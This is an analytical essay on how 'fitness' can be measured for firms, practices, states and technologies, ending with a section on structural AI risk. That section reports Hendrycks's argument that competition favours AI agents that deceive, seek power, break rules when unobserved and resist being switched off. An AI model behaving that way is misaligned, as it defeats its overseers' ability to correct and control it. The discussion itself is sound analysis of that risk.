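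The value-chain explanation, in which a firm grows because its customers are efficient, began as a model. In *Market Selection in Global Value Chains*, Mundt, Cantner and colleagues (2021) tested it with data on 56 industries in 43 countries from 2000 to 2014. They had no suitable data on firms, so they treated each country's industry, such as Spanish pharmaceuticals, as a competitor in a world market. In the median industry, a competitor's own productivity explained 12 per cent of the variation in growth, while the productivity of its whole chain of suppliers explained 18 per cent. Selection's share of productivity growth was 64 per cent using the first measure and 79 per cent using the second.

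The 12 and 18 per cent figures are more trustworthy. In retailing, selection's share went from −305 per cent to 4,314 per cent, which can happen when the change in total productivity, by which the share is divided, is close to zero. Even the starting figure of 64 per cent is many times what researchers find among firms, so competition between countries may differ too much from competition between firms to answer the question for bakeries and their mills.

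Many owners may not want their firms to grow. Bottazzi and colleagues attribute the weak link to "large degrees of behavioural freedom". They found that productive firms earn more without growing more, as one would expect if owners differ in what they do with their profits. But none of these studies measured what owners wanted. The researchers inferred this freedom from variation they could not otherwise explain, which could equally reflect luck or unmeasured traits. If the only sign that an owner lacks ambition is that the firm stayed small, the explanation is circular. Testing it would require asking owners about their plans before observing what their firms did.

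Easy borrowing could weaken the link between profit and growth, because firms that can borrow do not need profits to expand. Coad and colleagues note that economists usually take a strong link as a sign that firms cannot borrow. But easy credit does not explain why productivity predicts growth so poorly, since lenders ought to prefer productive firms. Credit may instead keep innovative firms alive until their products reach the market, as Dosi and colleagues suggest for high-technology start-ups, though they did not test this with data on loans. They cite firmer evidence that large, unrecoverable investments are an obstacle. In Austria, market shares shifted more slowly in industries that required such investments.

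### What the weak results count against

A trait that explains very little of the variation in firms' growth can still substantially change an industry over decades. In the simplest regression on American start-ups, a firm with twice another's productivity grew about 2 per cent a year faster. This estimate is imprecise, and it disappears when the regression includes a separate constant for each firm. But suppose it is right, and half of an industry's output initially comes from firms twice as productive as the others. After thirty years, those firms would produce 64 per cent of the output. Their advantage would be very hard to detect in any single year, because firms' yearly growth rates typically differ by 20 to 40 percentage points.

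A lasting trait can explain only the part of a firm's growth that repeats from year to year, and that part is small. Bottazzi and colleagues found that a firm growing 10 percentage points faster than average one year grew, on average, less than 2 points faster than average the next. If the rest of growth is independent from year to year, all of a firm's lasting traits together could explain at most about a fifth of the variation in yearly growth. The share that productivity explains should therefore be judged against that maximum rather than against 100 per cent.

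The decompositions are harder to explain away, because they measure how much selection changed average productivity rather than how well a trait predicts a firm's growth. If shifts between established firms contributed a tenth or less of productivity growth over seven years, selection among those firms was not the main reason productivity rose in money terms. Closures might also have contributed, but the four-country data could not show how much, because they did not distinguish firms that closed from firms that stopped filing accounts.

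These results are strong evidence against the claim that markets quickly move production from less productive to more productive firms across a broad industry, and even stronger evidence against the assumption that profitable firms expand in proportion to their profits. The American data do support the weaker claim that very unproductive firms are more likely to close. The results also do not show that selection is weak on every trait, since quality relative to price predicted success among compact cars.

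An economist who blames the proxy when productivity fails to predict growth can try profit, then quality, then the suppliers' productivity, and will eventually find something the growing firms had in common. Calling that trait fitness would bring back the circularity the proxies were meant to remove. To avoid this, the economist needs to choose the trait before looking at the results, or test it on firms other than the ones that suggested it.

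## What is fitness for institutions and practices that spread by imitation?

The studies of firms counted sales, jobs and closures, but not how often firms copied each other's methods. For a routine, a law or a custom, copying may matter more than any of those measures. Hodgson and Knudsen therefore measure the fitness of an interactor, such as a firm, by the propensity of its replicators, such as routines, to replicate, either by spreading to other firms or through spin-offs.

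Hodgson and Knudsen (2006) count a practice as copied only if the source helped to cause the copy and supplied the information that makes the two similar. Someone can pick up the habit of using chopsticks from a teacher, another diner or a film, and all of these count as copying. Two bakers who develop the same method independently have not copied each other, although they would look the same in a survey of methods as two bakers who had. Measuring fitness by imitation therefore requires evidence of who learned from whom, which isn't needed to count closures or sales.

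Hodgson and Knudsen say their definition avoids a tautology because fitness "does not simply mean survival". That reason is too weak, because if fitness meant the number of copies made, "the fittest are copied most" would be as empty as "the fittest survive". The word "propensity" in their definition is a better defence, because a routine can be apt to spread and still fail to spread through bad luck. Even then, explaining why something spreads requires a trait that can be identified separately from its spread. Ramsey and De Block (2015), in *Is cultural fitness hopelessly confused?*, cite the biologist David Sloan Wilson's example of the first four notes of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony. If the only sign that these notes are good at spreading is that they are everywhere, calling them good at spreading explains nothing. It would be informative if people hearing them for the first time remembered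 them better than other four-note phrases.

The definition also counts copies made by a firm's rivals towards its fitness, even when those copies help the rivals drive it out of business. It is also unclear how to add up copies of a firm's different routines. One bakery might pass a single routine to 30 competitors, while another passes 30 routines to a single spin-off. Both have produced 30 copies, but the first has changed one habit across the trade, while the second has created a firm much like itself. This problem doesn't arise when measuring how well a single routine spreads, but it makes the fitness of a firm hard to define.

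### The dispute over cultural fitness

Gabora (2011), in *Five Clarifications about Cultural Evolution*, argues that there is no objective way to determine cultural fitness. Biologists count offspring in the next generation, but an idea that everyone has abandoned can come back into fashion, so culture has no clear division between living and dead ideas and no generations to count. Ancestry is also unclear. Gabora gives the example of a couch shaped like a Scrabble tile rack, with letters for pillows, which could be descended from the game or from other furniture. What to count is unclear as well. The fitness of the *Mona Lisa* could be the number of prints, the number of people who like it, or the number who have tried to smile like it.

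Ramsey and De Block answer the first objection by saying that one can count holders at two dates and ignore generations, as biologists already do for species that breed several times in a life. They also propose counting only one copy per person. If a T-shirt sells badly until a film director wears it in interviews, and then a small group of film fans each buy twenty, the design's fitness depends on the number of fans, not the number of shirts. Similarly, a botanist who compares white and purple foxgloves counts plants, not flowers. The extra shirts may help the design win new wearers, but they don't themselves count toward its fitness.

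The reply about time is convincing. The rule about counting settles less, because someone still has to decide what it means to adopt the *Mona Lisa*. But the number of prints and the number of imitators are both facts, and they measure different things, as sales and survival do for a firm. Gabora's example therefore shows that the painting has several kinds of fitness rather than none. The couch is a harder case, because counting doesn't help if nobody can tell what was copied from what. Copying is often easier to trace among institutions. Legislators who borrow a statute usually leave a record of it, and the owner of a franchised restaurant has a contract with the company whose methods the restaurant uses.

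Ramsey and De Block also distinguish two easily confused traits of a practice. Transmissibility is the chance that someone who encounters the practice will adopt it, and stickiness is the chance that someone who has adopted it will keep it. Both vary between practices but hardly at all between genes, because a parent's gene normally has an even chance of reaching each child, who then has it for life.

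Suppose that no firm starts with either of two unrelated practices, and that every firm hears of both each year. Each year, half of the firms without the first practice adopt it, but half of those with it drop it. Only a tenth of the firms without the second practice adopt it, but 98 per cent of those with it keep it. After one year, 50 per cent of firms have the first practice and 10 per cent have the second. The first stays at 50 per cent, while the second overtakes it in the eighth year and levels off at 83 per cent. A researcher who equates fitness with the chance of being copied, as several writers on culture have done, would rank the first practice as fitter, even though the second is more common from the eighth year on.

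In 2009, Pontus Strimling, Magnus Enquist and Kimmo Eriksson showed that one practice can coexist stably with either of two others, even though one of those two would displace the other if they met. The coexistence suggests that all three are equally fit, but the displacement contradicts this, so no single scale of success can represent how they compare. Ramsey and De Block answer that forests behave in the same way. Where storms and fires keep opening sunny gaps, Douglas fir can coexist with hemlock or with spruce, but it does not follow that hemlock and spruce are equally fit. The comparison is fair, and it shows that the problem is no worse for fitness in culture than for fitness in biology. It also means that no ranking of practices holds everywhere, because a practice can be fitter only than particular rivals in a particular setting.

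### What the Price equation adds

In 2014 Claire El Mouden and colleagues applied the Price equation to culture in *Cultural transmission and the evolution of human behaviour*. The equation requires only a link between each later member of a population and the earlier ones that influenced it, so generations can vary in length and a member can have more than two parents.

Suppose one master baker wraps every loaf and another wraps none. Three apprentices learn only from the first. A fourth learns equally from both and wraps half the loaves, so each master gets credit for half of that apprentice. The first master's cultural fitness is then 3.5 and the second's is 0.5. The average share of loaves wrapped rises from 50 per cent among the masters to 87.5 per cent among the apprentices, and selection accounts for all of the rise. Now suppose that one of the three apprentices who learned only from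 the first master stops wrapping loaves to save paper. The average among the apprentices is then 62.5 per cent. Selection still contributes 37.5 points, but the apprentice's decision subtracts 25.

That second term bears on Gabora's most serious objection, which is that natural selection explains change only where people do not pass on what they have altered, and in culture they pass on such alterations all the time. El Mouden and colleagues accept much of this and conclude that change that does not come from selection matters far more for culture than for genes. But in the equation this is a matter of degree, and one could measure it for a given practice if one knew who had influenced whom.

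Few people have tried to calculate cultural fitness from data. Daniel Nettle, one of El Mouden's co-authors, observes in *Hanging On To The Edges* (2017) that Darwinian ideas about culture have been around for some forty years, yet social science journals are not "full of empirical calculations of cultural fitness". So defenders of the concept have shown that it is coherent, but not yet that it is useful.

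El Mouden and colleagues also prove that cultural fitness and genetic fitness are separate quantities. A celibate priest, for example, can have many pupils but no children. Similarly, a business practice can spread without raising the profits of the firms that adopt it, and one that does raise profits may not spread.

### Fashions in management

The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell gave a reason in 1983 to expect practices to spread without improving results. They described three pressures that make organisations in the same field alike. Governments and powerful customers force some practices on organisations. Managers who are unsure what works copy organisations that seem successful. Professional training teaches people in different organisations to regard the same methods as proper. An organisation that conforms gains legitimacy, meaning that outsiders accept it as sound and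 properly run, whether or not it becomes more efficient.

Staw and Epstein (2000), in *What Bandwagons Bring*, tested this on 100 of the largest American industrial companies. They chose three management fashions of the early 1990s: quality programmes, work teams and "empowerment", which meant giving employees more say. For each company, they counted press articles that mentioned it together with one of these fashions. Because press coverage may only reflect good publicity, they also used a list that George Easton and Sherry Jarrell had compiled after interviewing managers about total quality management, a company-wide system for finding and preventing defects. The list included 36 of the 100 companies.

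Companies linked with the fashions did not perform better. Those whose press coverage concentrated most on the three techniques had slightly worse returns a year later, and there was no significant effect over three to five years. Their reputations did improve. *Fortune* magazine asks executives and analysts to score companies each year, and companies with total quality management gained about 0.35 points between 1991 and 1995 compared with similar companies without it. The average score was 6.7, and companies typically differed from it by about 0.9. Press coverage raised a company's reputation even after Staw and Epstein controlled for whether it had really adopted total quality management.

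Chief executives whose companies the press linked with the fashions also received higher salaries and bonuses, but no more in shares or other long-term pay. The companies' financial performance had almost no effect on what their chief executives earned.

The evidence that these techniques did not improve performance is weaker than the evidence that they improved reputations. Staw and Epstein's estimate of the effect of total quality management on financial performance was positive, but so imprecise that their data are consistent with a gain of half a standard deviation. Easton and Jarrell reported in 1998 that performance had improved among the 108 adopters they followed. The safer conclusion is that adopters' reputations rose whether or not their performance improved.

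Wang's *The Surprising Impact of Fashions in Information Technology* found something similar among 109 large companies between 1994 and 2003. The more often articles mentioned a company alongside a fashionable technology, such as groupware or data warehouses, the higher its reputation the following year, even if the company had not invested in the technology.

A company's managers choose its techniques, so a technique can spread because it rewards managers. This selection explanation relies on a trait that can be measured independently, since one can check whether adopters' chief executives are paid more before seeing whether other companies follow. The explanation could also be false. Abrahamson (1996) argues that managers adopt fashions partly to close real gaps in performance, and a technique that spread for that reason should have spread fastest among companies with the largest gaps.

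Most of these fashions did not last. Staw and Epstein list more than a dozen techniques, including Theory Z and quality circles, of which all but the most recent had fallen from favour by 2000. In Ramsey and De Block's terms, they were highly transmissible but not very sticky. Their fitness would be very high if measured by the number of adopters at the peak, but low if measured ten years later.

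### Good practices that stay where they are

An experiment in India found the opposite case. In *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues gave free management consulting to randomly chosen plants of large textile firms and compared them with plants that did not get it. The practices were mostly simple, such as recording defects and keeping track of stock. Productivity rose by 17 per cent in the first year, and within three years the firms that received the advice had opened more plants. The 17 per cent figure is uncertain, because the experiment covered only 17 firms and an earlier version of the paper (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2011) put it at 11 per cent. But because the plants were chosen at random, the practices very probably caused the gain, which nobody can say as confidently about the American companies.

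According to J-PAL's *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India*, firms had often not adopted the less common of these profitable practices, such as daily factory meetings, because their owners had never heard of them. Owners knew about the simpler ones, such as measuring defects, but apparently doubted that these would be profitable. J-PAL calls this evidence speculative. Competition had not removed the badly managed firms. Bloom and colleagues suggest that the directors of better firms had too little time to run more plants, so these firms could not expand quickly enough to displace the badly managed ones.

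Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Do Management Interventions Last?*, returned after nine years to plants that had received management advice. The plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, often because a manager had left or the directors were too busy. If the losses came at a steady rate, a plant kept about 93 per cent of these practices each year, so the practices were fairly sticky. Many had spread to other plants of the same firm, but few had spread to other firms in the study.

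Whether these practices were fit depends on what counts as an adopter. They multiplied a good deal if each plant is an adopter, but hardly at all in nine years if each firm is, because spread between a firm's own plants is then growth rather than reproduction. Ramsey and De Block's rule of one copy per person does not settle this, because a firm is not a person. A researcher studying whether competitors learn from each other should count firms. To estimate how much of India's cloth comes from well-run looms, it is better to count plants or, better still, measure output.

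The American and Indian practices also overlapped, since total quality management includes recording defects and controlling stock. These methods made a large difference in Indian mills that had never used them, but no difference that Staw and Epstein could detect in America's biggest companies, many of which had probably used the basic methods for years. A practice's benefit to its holder, like its fitness, depends on the setting. But in both countries, the benefit to the firm was a poor guide to how widely the practice spread.

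### Institutions that leave no offspring

Researchers can at least count the adopters of a practice. Whole states and legal systems are seldom copied, so Bouchard's measure (persistence) and Van Valen's (expanding control over energy) seem suited to them.

Bouchard had in mind organisms such as the quaking aspen, which can grow into a forest of trunks from a single root system. The trunks don't seem to be offspring, and if the whole forest counts as one individual, it has none. But we can still ask how likely the forest is to exist in a thousand years, and we can ask the same about an institution such as the Swiss Confederation.

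Defining fitness as persistence requires specifying what has to persist. France has lasted for more than a thousand years as a country, but since 1792 it has had five republics, two empires and several kings, and has replaced its constitution about once a generation. A lineage can also persist by changing everything about itself, in which case its long life is not evidence that any particular institution is fit. The period must be specified too, because a state may be very likely to last ten years but very unlikely to last two hundred.

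Expansion avoids some of this, since states can grow or shrink without dying, and a researcher can measure their territory, revenue or energy use every year. But growth can come before a collapse. In 1942 Germany controlled most of continental Europe, while Switzerland had gained no territory. Judged by expansion over the previous five years, Germany was much fitter, but three years later it was under foreign occupation. Nobody in 1942 could have measured expansion over the long run, which Van Valen's supporters could say is what they mean, and waiting to see which states keep their gains is judging by persistence. A state can also expand by luck rather than because of its institutions, for instance when geologists find oil under it.

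### How much can the death of groups explain?

If selection among states or tribes works by elimination, the proportion of groups that disappear limits how much it can increase a custom's frequency. Suppose half of all groups have a custom and only groups without it die out, which is the largest effect selection could have in its favour. If 2 per cent of the groups die out, the custom's share among the survivors rises from 50 to 51 per cent. If 31 per cent die out, it rises to 72 per cent.

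Those two rates are close to the extremes that Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson found in New Guinea. Their 1995 paper, *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?*, used anthropologists' records of warfare between small communities, mostly from before colonial governments suppressed it. Between about 2 and 31 per cent of groups disappeared in each 25-year generation, depending on the region. The range is wide partly because some regions had only a handful of groups, so losing one more or one fewer would change the rate a great deal.

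Soltis, Boyd and Richerson concluded that customs that benefit a whole group could spread because groups without them died out, but that this would take at least 500 to 1,000 years. A simple calculation gives a similar figure. If 5 per cent of groups with a custom and 15 per cent of groups without it disappear in each generation, and surviving groups of both kinds split at the same rate to fill the gaps, the custom needs about forty generations, or a thousand years, to spread from a tenth of all groups to nine tenths. A custom that spread across a region in a century must have spread some other way, most likely by imitation.

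A group's members also rarely died with it. Survivors of a defeated group usually fled to relatives and friends elsewhere. The group is therefore a doubtful interactor under one of Hodgson and Knudsen's conditions, that an interactor's replicators will probably perish if it does. Refugees might give up their customs among new neighbours, but if they taught those customs instead, the group's defeat could help the customs spread.

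### States before and after 1945

Hodgson and Knudsen suggest that subset selection extends to nation states and even civilisations. Tanisha Fazal's *State Death* (2007) counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. By that definition, 66 of the 207 states that existed at some time between 1816 and 2000 died, 50 of them violently. So before 1945, states did differ in whether they survived.

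State deaths did not clearly depend on the states' institutions. Fazal found that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were especially likely to die. A state's location can be identified independently of its survival, and the mechanism is clear, because each rival fears that the other will seize the territory first. But a government cannot copy another country's location. If the states that survived the nineteenth century had certain laws in common, those laws may have helped them, or the states may have survived because they did not lie between rivals.

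Violent deaths of states have become very rare since 1945. Fazal attributes this to a norm against conquest, which the United States in particular has backed. North Vietnam absorbed South Vietnam in 1975, and Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, but a coalition of other states restored Kuwait within seven months. A few other states have ended peacefully, as East Germany did in 1990.

When almost every member of a population survives, survival is almost no guide to fitness, because the selection term in the Price equation is close to zero whatever traits the members have. There are also too few deaths to learn from. Suppose there are 190 states, and half have a constitution that doubles the yearly risk of death from one in a thousand to two in a thousand. Over twenty years, we would expect about four deaths in the riskier half and two in the safer half. But chance alone would leave the riskier half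 with no more deaths than the safer half more than a quarter of the time, and a researcher would then conclude that the constitution was harmless.

States can differ in robustness even when all of them survive. Somalia had no effective national government for most of the 1990s and 2000s but kept its seat at the United Nations. Somaliland, in the north, has governed itself since 1991, but hardly any other state recognises it. A count of recognised states therefore includes Somalia as a survivor and omits Somaliland. Somalia resembles Meyer and Zucker's permanently failing organisations, which last because outsiders have reasons to keep them going. Its expected fitness would probably have been much lower if its neighbours had been free to annex it, but a record of survival since 1945 cannot show that. Expansion is a more sensitive measure here because it also registers territory lost by states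 that survive, such as Ukraine since 2014.

Institutions have still changed a great deal in this period. France introduced value-added tax, a tax on the value that each business adds to a product, in 1954, and more than 170 countries now have one. Selection by elimination cannot explain this spread, since no state ceased to exist for lack of a value-added tax. Governments copied it from each other, the International Monetary Fund recommended it, and the European Union requires it of its members. The tax is one of the fittest institutions of the past century when fitness is measured by adoption, even though it has given the states that use it no detectable survival advantage.

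## What is fitness for a technology?

Like value-added tax, a technology can spread without making those who introduced it more likely to survive. Anyone who calls a technology fit therefore has to say whether they mean the design, the artefacts made to that design, or the firm that sells them.

QWERTY, the usual English-language keyboard layout, has done far better as a design than the first typewriters that used it or their sellers. Christopher Sholes and James Densmore developed it by 1872 for an early typewriter, which E. Remington and Sons began to manufacture the following year. According to Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the business was close to bankruptcy in 1878, and only about 5,000 QWERTY typewriters existed in the United States at the start of the 1880s. Almost all of those machines are now scrap, and Sholes had sold his rights for a fixed sum. Nobody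 patented the layout, so competitors could use it without paying (Galbraith and Kay, *Hidden in Plain Sight*, 2025). Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines with other layouts began to offer QWERTY too, and it is now on billions of computers and phones.

### Stock, flow, age and descent

Because a design can prosper when its makers do not, their sales and profits are poor measures of its fitness. Researchers can count other things instead:

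- Units in use: how many working artefacts follow the design.
- Share of new adoptions: what proportion of this year's buyers choose it.
- Years in use: how long people have gone on using it.
- Descent: how many later designs derive from it.

Counting units in use and counting new adoptions can give different results when artefacts last a long time. In Norway, almost nine in ten new cars in 2024 were fully electric, but well over half of the cars on the road still ran on petrol or diesel. The number of units in use mostly reflects past choices, as does the level of a firm's market share.

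The number of years a technology has been in use can be an even more misleading measure of its fitness. Florence cathedral has a fifteenth-century clock whose hand turns anticlockwise, which means the design has been in use for nearly 600 years. But clockmakers had abandoned it by about 1550, as the economist W. Brian Arthur notes in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983).

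ALGOL 60, a programming language that an international committee published in 1960, has high fitness if measured by its descendants but low fitness if measured by its use. Far fewer programmers wrote in it than in FORTRAN, which IBM had released three years earlier, but Pascal, C and many other languages derive from it.

### How an early lead can decide the winner

Buyers can compare the designs on sale, so new adoptions can be evidence of which design is better. That evidence is harder to interpret if a design's value depends on how many people have already adopted it. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) analyses a model in which each adoption makes a technology more attractive to later buyers, which economists call increasing returns to adoption.

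Suppose bakers are choosing between two new dough mixers, A and B. Each sale teaches the maker something, so the next mixer of that kind is worth one unit more to whoever buys it. There are two types of baker, R and S. R bakers naturally prefer A, and S bakers prefer B. If the makers have already sold nA and nB mixers, the next ones are worth:

| | Mixer A | Mixer B |
|---|---|---|
| To an R baker | 10 + nA | 7.5 + nB |
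| To an S baker | 7.5 + nA | 10 + nB |

Bakers arrive one at a time, and each is equally likely to be of either type. Each buys whichever mixer is worth more to them and keeps it.

At first, R bakers buy A and S bakers buy B. Suppose the first five to arrive are R, R, S, R and R, so that A has sold four and B one. The next baker, an S, buys A because it is now worth 7.5 + 4 = 11.5 to them, while B is worth 10 + 1 = 11. That sale increases A's lead to four, which makes A even more attractive to the next S baker, so everyone buys A from then on. Arthur calls this lock-in. B would have locked in instead if it had got three ahead first.

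The outcome can therefore depend on the order in which the buyers arrive. If three R bakers arrive before three S bakers, all six buy A, but if the three S bakers come first, all six buy B.

Until one mixer gets three ahead, A's lead is equally likely to rise or fall by one with each sale, as in a coin-tossing game. The race lasts nine sales on average. When A leads by x, its chance of winning is (x + 3) / 6, so it has an even chance at the start, two chances in three with a lead of one, and five in six with a lead of two. (An online explanation, *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, has the general version of this formula the wrong way round, so that a lead would reduce A's chance.)

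A mixer's expected fitness thus depends on how common it already is. Random arrivals, a form of drift, determine which mixer gets ahead, and selection then favours the leader. Explaining later sales by that lead is not circular, because anyone can count earlier sales before the next baker chooses. But the lead is not evidence that A was the better mixer to begin with.

Quality can still affect which technology is likely to win. Suppose S bakers value B at 14 + nB, so that B is better for the average baker. A now needs a lead of seven before S bakers switch to it, while B still needs a lead of only three. B's chance of winning rises to 70 per cent, but A still has a 30 per cent chance.

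These results depend on increasing returns. If past sales made no difference, each mixer would end up with about half the market. Some technologies, such as hydroelectric power, become less attractive as they spread, because the best dam sites get used up. Buyers then turn to whichever technology is behind, and early luck soon stops mattering. Arthur also recognised that two technologies can share a market if the returns to adoption eventually level off.

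He also assumed that nobody owns the technologies or sets their prices. A maker who set its own price could fight lock-in. When A gets three ahead, B's maker could keep the S bakers by offering a discount worth slightly more than half a unit, and the race would continue. Experiments give some reason to doubt that lock-in to a worse product is common. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) describes a 2009 study in which Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for such cases in laboratory markets and found none. But laboratory participants have not spent years learning to use one of the products.

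### Is QWERTY a bad keyboard?

David presented QWERTY as a real case of lock-in. When touch typing appeared in the late 1880s, its teachers adapted it to Remington's keyboard. Employers then had reason to buy QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout, and new typists had reason to learn it because offices had the machines. Manufacturers adopted QWERTY because they could change their keyboards cheaply, while typists could not easily change their habits. David concluded that competition had led the industry to standardise too early on "the wrong system".

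To judge whether QWERTY was the wrong system, we need a measure of performance that is independent of its success and its number of users, such as typing speed or hours of training. David compared QWERTY with a layout that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in the 1930s. He quoted Apple's claim that people could type 20 to 40 per cent faster on the Dvorak layout. He also cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s, which found that typists' extra speed repaid the cost of retraining them within ten days of full-time work.

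Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found almost no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. Their later article in Reason, *Typing Errors* (1996), sets out the problems with the Navy's evidence. Fourteen typists who retrained on Dvorak's keyboard went from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75 per cent, while 18 who had extra training on QWERTY gained only 28 per cent. But the Navy measured the Dvorak group's gain from the first test to the last, and the QWERTY group's from the average of the first four tests to the average of the last four. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that averaging the first four tests was enough to cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Averaging was reasonable, since three of the QWERTY typists had scored zero on their first test, but the Navy should have treated both groups alike. Dvorak, who held a patent on his keyboard, also ran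 the experiment himself.

Earle Strong of Pennsylvania State University ran a more careful trial for the US government, which published it in 1956. Ten typists trained for four hours a day and needed more than 25 days to type as fast on Dvorak's keyboard as they had on QWERTY. They then continued training alongside ten QWERTY typists of similar skill, who improved faster. In a 1973 study at Western Electric, six typists were 2.6 per cent faster on Dvorak's keyboard after 104 hours than they had been on QWERTY, but the study had no comparison group that received extra practice on QWERTY.

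An employer can use these trials to decide whether to retrain typists who already know QWERTY. They are a weaker guide to which layout would suit beginners better in the long run, because the typists in the trials had much more experience with QWERTY. Studies of hand and finger movements avoid that problem, and Reason reports that they found a difference of only a few percentage points between the two layouts.

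Liebowitz and Margolis also point out that manufacturers tried several other layouts, and "that they failed suggests" those layouts had no real advantage. This infers quality from success, which is circular if quality is then supposed to explain the success. Arthur's model also shows how a better layout could lose. The typing contests that Liebowitz and Margolis found in old newspapers don't show that QWERTY was faster, either. In 1889 Thomas Osborne typed 142 words a minute for five minutes on the Caligraph, which had a different layout. Frank McGurrin, the Remington champion, had won a five-minute contest the previous August with 95.8. Conditions may have differed, but the results show that QWERTY had strong rivals.

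Early typewriters had to avoid jams as well as allow fast typing. In Sholes's machine, the metal bars that printed the letters hung in a ring, and neighbouring bars tended to jam when a typist struck them in quick succession. Galbraith and Kay report that in Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, which has about 145,000 words, letters on neighbouring bars would have followed each other 146 times with QWERTY and 2,358 times with Dvorak's layout. By this measure, QWERTY suited the machine of 1873 much better. Modern keyboards have no bars to jam, so QWERTY's success today needs another explanation.

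Galbraith and Kay suggest that QWERTY is still efficient because it makes typists alternate hands, which is faster than using the same hand twice. They found that typists alternate hands throughout four of the five most common three-letter sequences, including "the". But five sequences are a small sample, and some very common pairs, such as "in", "er" and "re", take one hand on QWERTY but two on Dvorak's keyboard.

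The evidence counts against a large advantage for Dvorak's layout, but it can't rule out a small one. Even if Dvorak is slightly better, QWERTY may not be a market failure. Liebowitz and Margolis argue in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that a lasting early choice is a failure only if people knew of a better option and could have achieved it, after counting the costs of switching. The retraining trials make it unlikely that today's typists have such an option. Chance may still have helped to select QWERTY, since lock-in can happen even when the competing designs are equally good.

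### Counting a design's offspring

QWERTY has a few close relatives, including the French AZERTY and the German QWERTZ, though historians know little about how they developed. Open AI models, which developers publish for others to download and modify, have far more relatives and much better records. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. Developers can make a new model by fine-tuning an existing one (training it further for a particular purpose), compressing it, attaching a small trained add-on to it, or merging it with others. When a developer records which model the new one came from, researchers can treat the two as parent and child and draw a family tree.

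A technology's number of children can differ greatly from its number of descendants. Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, has 18 children but 146 descendants over several generations. Thirteen of the children are compressed copies with no offspring, and only two of the other five, which are fine-tuned, have any. Counting all 18 equally would ignore the difference between children that have offspring and those that don't.

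Some models have far more children than others. The data contain 191,072 pairs of a parent and its fine-tuned child, and nearly 120 million pairs of fine-tuned siblings. That works out to an average of about 1,250 siblings per fine-tuned model, so a few parents must have thousands of children each. Only about one fine-tuned model in five has a recorded grandparent.

The model with the most children is FLUX.1-dev, an image generator, but the most downloaded is Falconsai's detector of sexually explicit images. This is probably because someone who needs to filter images can use the detector as it is, while someone who wants pictures in a particular style has a reason to modify an image generator.

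A parent model with many children has not necessarily passed on its traits. Laufer and colleagues found that 23 per cent of children were for a different kind of task from their parent, and 15 per cent had a different licence. Developers also tended to make similar changes, such as listing support only for English when the parent supported many languages. As a result, siblings' descriptions resembled each other more than they resembled their parent's. Random changes would have made siblings less like each other than like their parent, because each would have changed in a different way. In the Price equation, such changes are not part of selection, so English-only models could become more common even if they had no more offspring than other models.

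The family trees are incomplete, because many developers do not record a parent and many companies keep their models private. Laufer and colleagues also treat different sizes of the same model, such as two versions of Alibaba's Qwen1.5, as unrelated if each has its own page. The number of offspring also does not measure use, since a child with no users counts as much as one with a million.

### Quality, profit and welfare

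The measures of a technology's success support different conclusions about its quality, its makers' profit and its users' welfare.

| Measure | Quality | Makers' profit | Users' welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units in use | Good enough that owners have not replaced it | Some evidence of past sales, if one firm controlled the design | Many people get some benefit from it |
| Share of new adoptions | Buyers prefer it at current prices and with its current number of users | Evidence of current sales, but not of the margin on each | Buyers expect it to serve them better than what else is on sale |
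| Years in use | Still works for someone, or costs too much to replace | Almost no evidence | Little evidence without the number of users |
| Later designs derived from it | Useful to developers and easy to modify | No evidence unless developers pay for a licence | Depends on how many people use the later designs |

We can infer profit from any of these measures only if we know who controls the design and what they charge. Every QWERTY typewriter a competitor sold added to the layout's success but earned Sholes nothing. Similarly, a company that lets people download its model for free may earn nothing from models derived from it, although it may gain in other ways, such as when developers buy its other services.

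Welfare is harder to infer because buyers compare technologies as they are now, not as they would be if earlier buyers had chosen differently. In the example where S bakers value B at 14 + nB, suppose A wins anyway. Each later baker is right to buy A, because B has had too few sales to improve. But if B had won and sold the same number of mixers, the average baker would have had a mixer worth two units more.

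## Which measure of fitness do arguments about structural AI risk assume?

Structural AI risk is the risk of harm that arises from competition and incentives among many actors, rather than from a single accident or misuse. The term comes from Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, gives an example in which two countries each set an AI system to answer any attack with all-out retaliation, one system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. The malfunction is an accident, but it starts a war only because the two governments distrusted each other enough to build such systems. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a slower loss of control, in which AI spreads through the economy until people can no longer earn a living, without any single system or event causing the damage.

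Arguments about structural AI risk use selection to predict that companies, governments or AI systems with certain features will do better than the rest and come to dominate, regardless of what most people want. Such a prediction needs a measure of "better", but most writers on the subject never define one.

### Copied most, or most influential?

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) makes the most openly Darwinian version of the argument. Hendrycks argues that companies and armed forces compete by adopting the most effective AI agents, systems that pursue goals with little supervision. An agent that may break the law when it won't get caught has more options than one that may never break it, so agents under weaker rules tend to perform better. Buyers copy the best performers, and the population fills with agents that deceive, seek power and resist being switched off.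 Hendrycks calls such agents selfish and concludes that "the most influential AI agents will be selfish".

He defines an AI system's fitness as its "degree of propagation". For software, one would expect this to mean the number of copies, and one passage does say that future populations will resemble "the most copied individuals". But other passages use other measures:

- Imitation: companies with weaker designs copy stronger ones, as TikTok's competitors copied its short clips.
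- Demand: products that sell well "propagate further and faster".
- Persistence: an AI system that is hard to switch off is more likely to last, and AIs might in the end "be what survives".
- Replacement: in a table of things that evolve, the fitter AI agents are those more likely to replace people and other AIs.

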